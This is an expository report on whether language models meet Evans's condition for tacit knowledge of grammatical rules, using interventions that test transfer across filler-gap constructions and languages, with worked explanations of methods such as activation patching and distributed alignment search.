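# Transfer of interventions across constructions and languages as evidence of a common cause in language models

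## Evans's condition and the experiments that test it

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Language models write fluent, grammatical sentences in many languages, but what inside them accounts for the grammar is an open question. A model might handle questions, relative clauses and other sentence patterns (*constructions*) with one general rule, or it might have a separate routine for each that is good enough to produce the right words. To find out, researchers look for a part of the model's internal activity that controls a grammatical choice in one construction, then check whether the same part controls that choice in another construction or language. They call the effect that carries over *transfer*. Transfer is usually partial, which makes it hard to interpret.

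The idea behind these tests comes from "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), in which the British philosopher Gareth Evans asked what it could mean to credit a speaker with *tacit knowledge* of a rule. Tacit knowledge is knowledge we ascribe to someone because of how their behaviour comes about, whether or not they can state the rule. Evans answered that a speaker tacitly knows a rule only if a single causal state underlies all the outputs that exemplify it. This report calls that requirement Evans's condition. Evans illustrated it with a tiny invented language.

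### A language of one hundred sentences

The language has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. *Fa* means that John is bald, *Ga* that John is happy, and *Fb* that Harry is bald.

A theorist could write down what these sentences mean in at least two ways. A list theory has 100 axioms, or basic statements, each giving the condition under which one sentence is true. A compositional theory has 21 axioms. Ten each pair one name with a person, ten each give the condition an object must meet to satisfy one predicate, and one combining axiom makes a sentence true if and only if the person named satisfies the predicate. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so nobody could choose between them by asking a speaker what the sentences mean.

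The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised a general version of this problem against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know a grammar. Budding (2025) recalls in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that Quine asked how anyone could tell which of many equally accurate sets of rules guides a speaker who can state none of them. Robins holds in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge* that an account of tacit knowledge must answer this by showing that a person uses one particular form of a theory rather than another with the same consequences.

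Evans looked to causes for the difference. He proposed that a speaker has a disposition for each name and predicate. For example, she tacitly knows that *a* stands for John if and only if she has a disposition of this kind: when she hears *a* joined to any predicate whose satisfaction condition she tacitly knows, she judges the sentence true if and only if John meets that condition. Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) stresses that Evans meant "disposition" in a full-blooded sense, in which ascribing a disposition means ascribing an underlying state that causes the pattern of judgements.

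On that reading, tacit knowledge of the list theory requires 100 separate states in the speaker, while tacit knowledge of the compositional theory requires, in Evans's words, "20 such states of the subject", one for each name and each predicate. The causal explanation of her reaction to any sentence must involve two of these states, and each state must figure in the explanation of her reactions to the ten sentences that contain its word. Evans spoke of tacit knowledge of syntactic as well as semantic rules, so it is natural to extend the condition to syntax.

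Under the definition, the state for *F* produces a correct judgement about *Fb* only if the speaker also has the state for *b*. Wright objects that this makes the account circular, since it explains knowledge of names by way of knowledge of predicates and the other way round. It also limits what a test can show. A speaker who fails on *Fb* may have the state for *F* but lack the state for *b*, so a single failure does not show which state is missing.

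Evans did not think of these states as beliefs. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous can avoid it, warn the family, build up a tolerance with small doses, or poison an enemy with it. A rat that once fell sick from it just stays away. The state behind a speaker's grasp of *a* is more like the rat's, because it is used only for understanding sentences. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) goes further and concludes that such a state "isn't any form of knowledge". That may be right, but the experiments can proceed either way, because they test the causal claim.

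### The mirror constraint

The Oxford philosopher Martin Davies developed Evans's proposal and restated it in terms of derivations. On his account, roughly, a component mechanism embodies tacit knowledge of a rule if the mechanism's causal role between representational states has the same structure as the rule's role between premises and conclusions (Davies 1994, in *The Mental Simulation Debate*).

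In the compositional theory, the derivation of the meaning of *Fa* uses the axiom for *a*, the axiom for *F* and the combining axiom. The derivation for *Fb* replaces the axiom for *a* with the axiom for *b* but uses the same axiom for *F*, as do all ten derivations of sentences with *F*. Davies requires the speaker's mind or brain to match this structure, with one mechanism at work in all ten of the corresponding causal processes. Philosophers call this the mirror constraint. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, gives the plainest version, on which a causal structure that parallels the logical structure of a theory is both necessary and sufficient for tacit knowledge of it.

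Heal also noticed that Davies's mirror constraint is permissive. Suppose people had a spare heart inside them, on which an unconscious process could run trials. Their predictions about other people's hearts would hold, fail and change together, just as if they came from a theory of hearts, so by Davies's constraint these people would tacitly know such a theory. The constraint applies whatever format a system uses to carry its information, which makes it useful for studying language models, since they contain numbers rather than written sentences.

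The compositional theory has 21 axioms, but Evans asked for only 20 states. The combining axiom has no state of its own because the dispositions for names and predicates already concern what happens when the two are joined. Wright treats this as a defect, since the theory would be crippled without the combining axiom, yet Evans's account makes that axiom redundant. The defect matters more for grammar than it did for Evans's example. The rules that researchers look for in language models, such as the rule that a verb must match the number of its subject, resemble the combining axiom far more than an axiom about John, because they govern how parts go together, whatever the words.

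Davies compared the compositional theory with a merged theory, which has no separate combining axiom because each of its ten predicate axioms includes its own instruction for combining with a name. The merged theory therefore has 20 axioms, while the compositional theory has 21. In the subtitle of his 1987 paper, Davies asks whether "a 5% difference" can matter. He thought it could, provided the right evidence was available.

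### Acquisition, loss and revision

Evans expected a satisfactory neurophysiology to settle which theory a speaker tacitly knows. Without one, he looked for evidence in how speakers gain and lose their abilities.

A learner can hear every word of the language in just nineteen sentences, those that join each of the ten names to *F* and each of the ten predicates to *a*. If she then understands the other 81 sentences without further teaching, the compositional theory explains why, since she already has all the states she needs. On the list theory, the other 81 abilities have nothing to do with the first nineteen, so it would be a coincidence if she acquired them too.

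If injury or forgetting destroys the state for *F*, the speaker should stop understanding all ten sentences with *F* at once but still understand the sentences without *F*, such as *Ga*. A speaker with 100 separate states could stop understanding *Fa* and still understand *Fb*.

Davies added a test based on revision. Suppose a speaker has wrongly taken *Fa* to mean that John is bearded, and now learns that it means that John is bald. If a single state underlies her understanding of *Fa*, *Fb* and *Fc*, her understanding of the other two should change as well, without separate correction. Revision can also distinguish the compositional theory from the merged one. If the speaker came to hear all 100 sentences as claims about the past, the compositional theory could explain this by one change to its single combining rule, while the merged theory would need ten changes, one for each predicate.

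Davies's reason for wanting this extra test also matters for experiments that damage a network to see what breaks. He imagined a speaker whose internal theory is, by stipulation, the list theory. Her brain stores the 100 meanings in a ten-by-ten grid, and two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, one supplied along the rows and the other along the columns. When a supply line fails, a whole row or column dies, and she loses all ten sentences containing a particular name or predicate. This is the pattern of loss that the compositional theory predicts, even though she has stored a list. Davies's diagnosis was that the supply lines are not sensitive to the information in the cells, so if she is corrected on *Fa*, the nutrients do nothing to update *Fb*.

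*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects that a cleverer version of the nutrient story might imitate joint revision too, and that Davies did not fully explain what makes a causal structure carry information. This seems a fair objection to defining tacit knowledge by revision. As evidence, though, joint revision is still much harder to imitate than joint loss.

Wright further objected that Evans had the order of authority backwards, because scientists would use the data on acquisition and loss to decide which neurophysiological theory to accept. He also found it unclear when neural states should count as one state or as two. This second objection applies fully to language models, where a researcher can divide up the same numbers in endlessly many ways.

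Wright also asked why a theorist persuaded by all this evidence should adopt the compositional theory, when one could keep the list and add a remark that some single state is involved in every sentence containing *a*. Alexander Miller replied that if a theory has to yield the right meanings to be satisfactory, it is thereby a theory of meaning. Whichever of them is right, an experiment can test the claim in Wright's added remark.

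### Why good performance is not enough

A common cause is a single factor that influences several effects, so changing it changes them all. For example, low air pressure both makes a barometer fall and brings a storm, but turning the barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather. Evans's condition requires a common cause inside the speaker whose effects are the outputs that exemplify the rule. Davies, in a passage that Budding quotes, asked whether, for such a group of outputs, there is "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor".

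A perfect score does not answer that question, because a speaker with 100 separate states would also get all 100 sentences right. Budding makes the same point with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". In one version, a single internal process handles every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, however it is phrased. In another, the network has memorised the answer to each prompt. The two versions give identical outputs on those prompts.

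Showing that success in one construction goes along with success in another does not help much either. Suppose a researcher tests fifty models and finds that the ones that do well on questions also do well on relative clauses. The common cause is probably the amount of text each model trained on, and more text would improve two separate routines just as surely as it would improve one shared rule.

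New test items do better because they rule out plain memorisation. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. It might conform to a rule about ears (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) or one about pupils (slitted for cats, round for dogs). Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish the two rules. But the result would only show which rule fits the network's outputs, not what produces them or whether they all have the same cause.

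The researcher therefore has to change something inside the model. If a common factor handles every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, changing that factor should change the answers to all of those prompts. In the network that memorised its answers, changing one stored pair should leave the others unchanged. Budding presents this as the reply to Quine that interventions make possible. The test has mostly remained a thought experiment for human speakers, but it is routine for language models because researchers can inspect and change every number in the system.

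### Inside a language model

Nearly all of today's language models are *transformers*, a design from 2017. They predict tokens, which may be words or pieces of words, though "word" is precise enough here. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should be among the most probable.

That computation uses two kinds of numbers. Training adjusts the *weights*, which then stay fixed. The model uses the weights to compute new *activations* for each text. A *unit* is one coordinate of the activations, and its value varies from sentence to sentence.

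A language model first turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then reads the vector at each word position and adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier words to the current position. A head scores each earlier position, mixes the information there in proportion to the scores, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, an output step turns the final vector into probabilities for the next word.

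Now consider *agreement*, the matching of form between words, here between a verb and the number of its subject:

- The key to the cabinets **is** …
- The keys to the cabinets **are** …

These two sentences form a *minimal pair*, meaning that they differ only in the feature under test, here the number of the subject, and in the verb form that depends on it. The word just before the verb is the same in both, so whatever makes the model give a higher probability to "is" in one case and "are" in the other must come from earlier in the sentence.

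A researcher can look for it with an *interchange intervention*. She runs the model on a source sentence, "The keys to the cabinets", and records the residual stream at the last word after some middle layer. Then she runs it on a base sentence, "The key to the cabinets", overwrites part of the vector at the same layer and position with the recorded value, and lets the remaining layers run. If the model now prefers "are" after the singular subject, the replaced part carried information about number, and the later computation used it. Replacing the whole vector will often make the model behave as if it had been given the source sentence, which is unsurprising. Researchers therefore replace as little as they can: one unit, the output of one head, or the vector's value along a single direction, which is the simplest case of a *subspace*.

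To test for transfer, she tries the direction she found in these sentences on another construction, such as "The key that the sailors lost". If swapping the value along that direction flips the verb here too, then the same thing in the model controls agreement in both constructions. This closely parallels the toy language, with agreement in place of the rule, the constructions in place of the ten sentences with *F*, and the direction as the candidate for a common cause.

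An interchange intervention is closer to Davies's revision than to Evans's loss. Knocking out a component could impair two constructions for a reason unrelated to what the component represents, like a failed nutrient supply. An interchange instead replaces one value with another, such as singular with plural, and the researcher predicts a specific change in the output. The prediction can hold in both constructions only if both outputs depend on the content of the changed value.

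### Standing states and passing activations

An interchange intervention comes closer to Evans's condition but does not match it, because Evans's states are lasting features of the speaker. She has her state for *F* even when she is silent or asleep. In a language model, the natural counterparts of these *standing states* are the weights, or particular components with the weights they contain. An interchange intervention leaves every weight unchanged. It alters some activations while the model processes one sentence, and the alteration does not carry over to the next sentence.

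Moreover, the value that the researcher swapped carries the information that this particular subject is plural, not a rule. In Davies's terms, the activation corresponds to a premise ("the subject is plural") and the model's preference for "are" corresponds to a conclusion. The mechanism that leads from one to the other is what would embody tacit knowledge of the rule. When the researcher changes the premise and the conclusion changes, she learns that some mechanism connects them. When the same direction works in two constructions, she learns that the premise takes a common form in both.

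Budding's main example includes interventions on both activations and weights. To find where a model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) corrupted its activations until it gave wrong answers, then restored them piece by piece until the right answer came back. They found that multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers mattered most. Next they edited the weights of one such block so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to paraphrased prompts not used in the edit. Budding reads this as preliminary evidence of a causal common factor. The weight edit is also much closer to what Evans and Davies had in mind, because it changed a lasting part of the model. Davies himself denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, and Budding disagrees with him. Experiments on grammar, however, mostly swap activations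 rather than edit weights.

When such a swap transfers, something lasting must explain why two constructions use the same direction. A component *writes* a signal if its output changes the residual stream along that direction, and *reads* the signal if its output depends on the value there. The two constructions may share a writer, a reader, or both. If they share only a writer, one attention head might carry the subject's number forward in both "The key to the cabinets" and "The key that the sailors lost", while separate later components turn that signal into a verb form in each construction. The model then has one way of finding the subject's number and two ways of applying it. If they share only a reader, a different head might carry the number in each construction, with both heads writing along the same direction because a single later component reads from it. The model then has two ways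 of finding the number and one way of applying it. Sharing both the writer and the reader comes closest to what Evans required.

The swap could give the same result in all three cases, because it happens after the model writes the information and before it reads it. A swap late in the model is even weaker evidence of a common cause. The model uses the same output step for every sentence, so a direction that only favours "are" over "is" will transfer between any two constructions that end in that choice, even if the model arrives at the choice separately in each.

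## Choosing the constructions and languages that one rule should cover

Evans's condition concerns all the outputs that exemplify a rule, so applying it requires first deciding which outputs those are. This is easy in his invented language, where anyone can see which ten sentences contain *F*. It is harder in English, because linguists who agree about which sentences are grammatical still disagree about which of them follow from the same rule.

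Filler-gap dependencies show the problem well. In "I know what the lion ate", nothing follows the verb "ate", although a lion has to eat something. The missing object is "what", which stands earlier in the sentence. Linguists call the displaced phrase the filler and the empty position the gap. Several constructions have both:

- Question: What did the lion eat?
- Relative clause: the gazelle which the lion ate
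- Cleft: It was the gazelle that the lion ate.
- Topicalization: The gazelle, the lion ate.

### Two grammars for the same sentences

Grammar A has one filler-gap rule for all four constructions. It allows a filler at the front of a clause if the clause lacks a phrase that the filler can supply. A few minor rules cover the remaining differences, such as the "did" in the question.

Grammar B has four rules, one for each construction. Each rule describes its whole construction and includes its own requirement that the clause contain a gap. The two grammars accept the same sentences, and both reject "What did the lion eat the gazelle?" Grammar B resembles the merged theory in Davies's example, where every predicate axiom repeats the instruction for combining words.

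Suppose a language model has four separate mechanisms, one for each construction. If English has the rules of Grammar B, the model meets Evans's condition for each construction. If English has the single rule of Grammar A, the same model fails the condition, because no one state causes all the outputs that exemplify the rule. The researcher therefore needs a grammar before she can interpret her result, and preferably two that predict different results.

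Suppose a researcher has found a site where an intervention makes the model expect a gap in questions. She then intervenes at the same site on other kinds of sentences. The two grammars predict the following.

| Where she tries the site | If the model tacitly knows Grammar A | If the model tacitly knows Grammar B |
|---|---|---|
| Other questions | Transfer | Transfer |
| Relative clauses | Transfer | No transfer |
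| Clefts | Transfer | No transfer |
| Topicalization | Transfer | No transfer |
| Subject-verb agreement | No transfer | No transfer |

Only the three middle rows distinguish the grammars, which affects the choice of constructions. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested seven constructions, three of which are questions: one kind after verbs like "know", one after verbs like "wonder", and ordinary main-clause questions. Grammar B predicts transfer among these three as firmly as Grammar A does, so an average over all seven would favour Grammar A too much. Transfer between the questions and the other four constructions is a better test.

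The "No transfer" entries for Grammar B are also slightly too strong. An interchange intervention changes a premise, here something like "a filler has appeared but its gap has not", and four separate rules could all use that premise. So transfer from questions to clefts is evidence against Grammar B but does not refute it.

### What linguists say about the rule

Grammar A simplifies a proposal from Chomsky's *On WH-Movement*, which described a core grammar of English with just two rules for moving phrases, "Move NP" for noun phrases and "Move wh-phrase" for phrases with words like "who" and "which". Chomsky used the second rule for questions, relative clauses, comparatives, topicalization and clefts. Topicalized sentences contain no wh-word, so he proposed that one is present earlier in the derivation, roughly "this book, what I asked Bill to read", and that another rule deletes it. He derived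 many clefts by putting "it is" in front of a topicalized sentence.

His main evidence was that these constructions have the same limits. The filler can be several clauses away from its gap, as in "This book, I asked Bill to get his students to read". But it cannot belong to a gap inside certain phrases, which linguists call islands. "This book, I accept the argument that John should read" is unacceptable, and so is "This book, I wonder who read". Questions have the same restrictions. If each construction had its own rule, these shared limits would be a strange coincidence.

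Separate rules could also have similar limits because the constructions do similar jobs in conversation. This could happen if all constraints on linguistic form follow from how constructions package information. Cartner, Kogan and colleagues describe a continuing debate over that view, with islands as one area of disagreement. Chomsky wrote that his general claim could not "be demonstrated but only suggested".

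He also argued from economy, writing that anyone who posits a second rule with the same effects as the first needs "a substantial argument" for it. This principle is useful for someone writing a grammar, but it is weak evidence about a language model, because training rewards accurate predictions and is not guaranteed to find the shortest set of rules.

Joan Bresnan held that a separate deletion rule produces comparatives like "Mary isn't taller than she was five years ago". Chomsky replied that some American dialects have an audible "what" in the same position ("John is taller than what Mary is"), and that other dialects delete it. Falk recounts in *Wh Movement as Movement* that linguists had both long-distance movement and long-distance deletion rules until work in the 1970s introduced a single "Move wh". Comparatives would be a good addition to the seven constructions because the two sides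 disagree about the rule itself. On Chomsky's account, a site found in questions should also work in comparatives. Bresnan instead grouped comparatives with sentences like "They have many more enemies than we have friends", so on her account transfer between those two is the safer prediction.

Grammar B is harder to find in the literature. The obvious place to look is the work of Ivan Sag, who defended constructions against Chomsky's later view that they are only "taxonomic artifacts", by-products of more general principles. But Sag, in *Explaining Constructional Diversity*, does not give each construction an unrelated rule. He lists five kinds of English filler-gap clause:

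- questions;
- exclamations ("What a fool he is!");
- topicalized clauses;
- relative clauses that begin with a word like "who";
- clauses like "the happier I became" in "The more people I met, the happier I became".

All five constructions are subtypes of one general pattern, a filler followed by a clause with a matching gap, and each subtype adds its own requirements. The auxiliary verb comes before the subject in "How tall is Kim?" but cannot do so in a topicalized clause. A relative clause can begin with "pictures of whom", but an embedded question cannot. A whole verb phrase can be topicalized, as in "Go to the store, he wouldn't", but it cannot introduce a question. Falk notes in *Phrase-Structure Grammar* that relative clauses are the only subtype in which "who" or "which" must refer to the same thing as the noun that the clause modifies.

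So Sag's grammar has two layers, and for the gap itself it makes the same prediction as Grammar A. Chomsky also allowed that questions and relatives differ, though he doubted that the differences belonged in the movement rule. An experiment that only transfers the expectation of a gap cannot distinguish his account from Sag's. To do that, a researcher would have to look for the states responsible for peculiarities such as the order of subject and auxiliary, and test whether those states are specific to particular constructions or more general. Boguraev and colleagues took a step toward this. They coded whether each pair of constructions matches in four respects, including the type of filler and the position of the auxiliary, to see whether matching pairs transfer better.

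Sag's five kinds do not include clefts. His diagram allows further types, but someone who defines the rule by his list would have no prediction for clefts.

Negative polarity items, such as "any" and "ever", present the same difficulty. They need a licensing context, so "No student has ever left" is fine but "The student has ever left" is not. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, contrast two traditions. William Ladusaw (1979) proposed that all licensing contexts must be downward entailing, meaning that a claim about a group implies the same claim about any part of it. For example, if no student ate fruit, then no student ate apples. But questions also license "any", as in "Has the actor sold any tickets?", and they don't have this property. Frans Zwarts and Anastasia Giannakidou (both 1998) therefore distinguished several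 types of item and licensing context. Kumon and Yanaka test eight contexts, including negation, conditionals, "only", superlatives and questions. If a state found under negation has no effect in questions, the model lacks Ladusaw's rule, but it may still follow a grammar that treats negation and questions separately.

### Negative cases

Evans's condition is too easy to meet as it stands. A language model uses the same output step for every sentence, so that step is a single causal state behind all questions, all relative clauses and everything else. Nobody would call it tacit knowledge of the filler-gap rule, because it also produces every sentence that does not involve the rule. In Evans's example, a speaker who loses the state for *F* still understands the ninety sentences without *F*. The researcher needs to check the same thing in a language model by testing her intervention site on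 outputs that do not exemplify the rule.

Each negative case should resemble the constructions the rule covers in some way that might produce transfer by accident. Boguraev and colleagues used subject-verb agreement, in sentences like "The boys that the man liked are", because the subject is about as far from its verb as a filler is from its gap. But agreement holds between parts of the same clause and involves no gap. If an intervention at the same site also transferred to agreement, the site would probably carry earlier information in general.

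Their other negative case gives the model the same final choice for a different reason. A sentence can end after "I know who the man liked", while "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". The same choice between a full stop and "him" arises after "some man ran" and "some man liked", but there it depends on the verb. A site that controlled both choices might represent only whether an object should come next. Kumon and Yanaka used a task less related to grammar, asking their models to complete sentences like "Paris is the capital of".

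These cases rule out crude explanations but are fairly easy to pass, because a site could have no effect on agreement or capital cities and still be much broader than the filler-gap rule. Chomsky's paper suggests harder cases. In "As for this book, I think you should read it", a phrase at the front again belongs with a later position, but a pronoun fills that position. Chomsky held that this sentence involves no movement, and pointed out that "John, who do you think saw him" is acceptable while "John, who do you think saw" is not. Under his grammar, a state for the filler-gap rule should treat "this book" differently depending on whether the sentence includes "it".

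Chomsky also concluded that clefts with adverbs like "reluctantly" do not come from the wh-rule, though he called some of his judgements about such sentences "quite insecure". In "It was only reluctantly that I ordered the students to refuse", the reluctance can only be about the ordering, not the refusing. A noun phrase in a cleft, however, can belong to a much deeper clause, as in "It is John that I want Bill to tell Mary to meet". A researcher who put both kinds into one set of clefts could get weak transfer even from a model that had learned Chomsky's grammar perfectly.

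The choice of negative cases depends on the grammar as much as the choice of positive ones does. In "John seems to be certain to win", "John" is the one who would win, so it too appears away from the position where it gets its role. Chomsky assigned this movement to "Move NP", which makes the sentence a negative case for the wh-rule, but it would be a positive case in a grammar with a single rule for all movement.

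A site that fails a negative case may still contain a direction that serves only the rule being tested. For example, one attention head can encode a subject's number and a filler's presence along different directions, so the head as a whole would serve both rules.

### Whether the rule can extend to another language

An English speaker who picks "are" in "The keys to the cabinets are" follows a rule of English, and a French speaker who picks "sont" in "Les clés des armoires sont" follows a rule of French. Only English sentences exemplify the English rule, so Evans's condition for that rule requires one state to underlie the English sentences, but doesn't require the same state to underlie the French ones. A bilingual person or multilingual model with a separate state for each language would meet the condition for both rules.

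An intervention on grammatical number might work throughout English and throughout French but never transfer between them. That would not count against the model's tacit knowledge of either language's agreement rule, so it would be a mistake to report it as a failure to learn agreement.

If the intervention does carry over, this supports the stronger claim that one state represents an abstract feature such as number in both languages. It does not show that one rule covers both languages, because separate mechanisms could still choose the English and French verb forms.

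Languages differ in whether they have a grammatical feature and in which values it can take. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) studies fifteen languages, but only seven appear in all three of its phenomena: number agreement, the gender of pronouns, and filler-gap dependencies. Chinese has no grammatical number, so number agreement can't be tested there. Arabic, which the paper discusses as a further example, distinguishes singular, dual (exactly two) and plural, whereas the English plural includes two. A linguist has to decide whether the English and Arabic plurals are the same value, and poor transfer between them might only reflect this mismatch.

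Theories of universal grammar support the opposite view. Chomsky describes universal grammar as a system of principles that determines the possible linguistic representations and rules in any language. The later version that Sag quotes drops even constructions, leaving only universal principles and a set of parameters whose values differ between languages. On this view, English and French agreement come from the same system with different settings, so it is misleading to call them rules of two unrelated grammars. Sentences in both languages exemplify the shared principle. Evans's condition, when applied to that principle, therefore requires one state across languages, and a failure of transfer would count against tacit knowledge of the principle.

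This is a reasonable way to apply the condition, but it depends on what a universal principle does. If it limits which grammars a child can acquire, a bilingual could have two grammars that each obey it but share no state. Sharing follows only if the principle is itself at work whenever someone produces or understands a sentence. Similarity between languages is not enough to establish an innate principle either, because functional pressures on how languages evolve could also make them alike. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues mention both innate constraints and these pressures as reasons for shared structure.

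Chomsky also called the common assumption that conditions on rules never vary "somewhat arbitrary". One of his conditions stops certain rules from reaching into English clauses with a tensed verb. Korean does not formally distinguish tensed from untensed clauses, but he cites Kim (1976) as showing that it has a similar condition. The clauses exempt from the Korean condition are the complements of certain "assertive" verbs, which are close in meaning to the English verbs that take infinitives. He suggested that both conditions might be special cases of something more abstract.

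He expected movement to vary too. By his account, many languages, including Russian and German, let a question word move to the front of its own clause but not out of an embedded clause, which English allows in "What did you tell Mary that she should meet?" So even a believer in universal grammar should expect an intervention that creates a gap in the question word's own clause to transfer between English and Russian more readily than one that creates a gap in an embedded clause.

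## Finding a candidate state and measuring transfer

Suppose a researcher has chosen two constructions, A and B, that one rule should cover, along with some negative cases that it should not. She then looks for a single state inside the model that could be behind both A and B, usually by searching in A first. She can repeat the search in B and count how many of the same parts of the model turn up, which measures overlap. Or she can use what she found in A to change the model's output in B, which measures transfer. Overlap shows that the model processes both constructions in the same place, while transfer shows that the same intervention works in both. Her search method largely determines which of these she can measure.

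### Changing one neuron at a time

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for neurons that control subject-verb agreement in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. Take the prompt "The doctor near the cars", which needs the verb "observes" rather than "observe". Their measure starts from a ratio with the wrong form on top:

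y = p(observe) / p(observes)

If the model handles agreement correctly, y is below 1. They then run the model on "The doctors near the cars" and record the value of one neuron. Returning to the singular prompt, they set that neuron to the recorded value, keep the other neurons at their original values, and compute the ratio again. Call the new ratio y\*. The neuron's *natural indirect effect* is the average of this quantity over many prompts and verbs:

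(y\* − y) / y = y\*/y − 1

If y rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the effect is 1. An effect of 0 means the neuron makes no difference, and a negative effect means it favours the wrong form. The effect is "indirect" because the plural subject influences the verb only through this neuron. It is "natural" because the neuron takes a value that a real sentence gave it, rather than an arbitrary value such as zero.

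For each case, Mueller and colleagues kept the 30 neurons with the largest effects, then computed the *unit overlap*, the share of these neurons that two cases have in common. One of their models, XGLM, has 25,600 neurons, so two random sets of 30 would share 0.04 neurons on average, and even a few shared neurons far exceed chance. But the cutoff is arbitrary, so a neuron that ranks 29th in English and 31st in French counts as unshared. Changing neurons one at a time also underestimates the effect of those that matter only in combination.

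Mueller and colleagues took each neuron's new value from a sentence in the same language, so a neuron could signal a plural subject with a high value in English and a low value in French and still rank near the top in both. The overlap they found shows that the shared neurons matter in both languages, but not that they carry the same signal.

### Comparing grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

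Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, borrowed their method from neuroscience, where researchers locate a brain region for faces by comparing the brain's responses to faces and to other objects. Their materials came mainly from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 English phenomena. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence.

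They ran the model on every sentence and recorded the activation of each unit in the residual stream at the last word. For each unit, they compared the absolute values for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences using Welch's t-test, which measures how far apart two averages are relative to the spread within each group. They kept the 1% of units with the largest t-statistics, which is 768 of the 76,800 units in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 1,600 units each).

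A unit can respond differently to errors without causing the model's grammatical choices, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues followed the ranking with *ablation*. They selected units using half of the sentence pairs, set those units to zero, and measured how often the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they zeroed a random 1% of units.

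Ablation is the computational version of Evans's test of loss, so Davies's nutrient example applies to it. Ablating random units controls for the harm that any ablation does, but it can't rule out that the selected units matter for processing sentences in general. The ranking also uses activations at the end of the sentence, after the error, so a highly ranked unit may respond to the error without having helped to choose the verb.

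The overlap between the units found for two phenomena has to be compared with both the overlap expected by chance and the highest overlap the method can produce. Two random sets of 768 units would share about eight, or 1%. The highest possible overlap is below 100% because the search does not return exactly the same units each time. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran it separately on two halves of the data for the same phenomenon, the two sets overlapped by 63% to 95%. An overlap of 60% between different phenomena might therefore be about as high as the method allows.

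Ablation can also measure transfer. The researcher would zero the units she found for subject-verb agreement and measure how much worse the model does on another kind of agreement, such as that between "the boys" and "themselves".

### Patching attention heads

In *activation patching*, a researcher performs an interchange intervention on a component's whole output. She can do this for every attention head to map which heads matter. The patch has no trained parameters, so she cannot overfit it to her sentences.

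Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched attention heads in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Their sentence pairs differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, as with "executive" and "executives", and they measured the change in the difference between the *logits* of the two verb forms. A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. They searched English and Spanish sentences separately, and the same head in layer 13 had the largest effect in both.

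Kumon and Yanaka patched attention heads, multilayer perceptrons and the residual stream separately in each construction, then checked whether the entire maps of scores, not only the top heads, followed the same pattern. They looked at heads because two constructions could produce similar activations in the residual stream through different heads, and patching heads provides evidence about what writes the signal.

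An attention head can write different signals along different directions. If the same head matters in questions and relative clauses, patching its whole output in each construction separately cannot show whether it writes the same signal in both.

Little overlap doesn't show that the mechanisms differ either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits, which are sets of connections between components that are enough to perform a task. For subject-verb agreement, it varied how common the nouns were and repeated each extraction on three samples of sentences, producing 75 circuits across five models. Circuits for common and rare nouns overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated samples with equally common nouns, so most of the difference between them was noise from the extraction. In the copying task that the paper studied first, circuits with different structures still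 transferred broadly.

### Learning a direction

A model may spread a feature such as grammatical number over many units, so that the feature is visible only along some direction in activation space, not in any one coordinate. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses an optimisation procedure to find that direction.

Write b for the activation on the base sentence, s for the activation on the source sentence at the same layer and position, and a for the direction, a vector of length 1. The intervention replaces b with

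b + (s · a − b · a) a

The dot product s · a multiplies the matching coordinates of s and a and adds the results. It gives the position of s along the direction a. The formula moves b along a until b and s have the same position in that direction, and changes nothing else about b.

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Let a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 0) and s = (3, 1).

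- The position of s along a is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.
- The position of b along a is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.
- The difference is 2, so the formula adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) to b.
- The new activation is (2.2, 1.6).

The resulting activation's position along a is 2.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.6, the same as that of s. Its position along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still 0.8, the same as that of b. Patching the whole activation would have given (3, 1), and patching only the first unit would have given (3, 0). Both coordinates of the DAS result differ from those of b and s, so patching individual units could not have produced it.

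DAS starts with a random direction a, applies the intervention to many pairs of sentences, and adjusts a to raise the probability of the word that should follow the source sentence. The model's weights stay fixed. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 English tasks, and DAS produced the largest effects. Part of its advantage comes from training on the model's output, which also lets it overfit.

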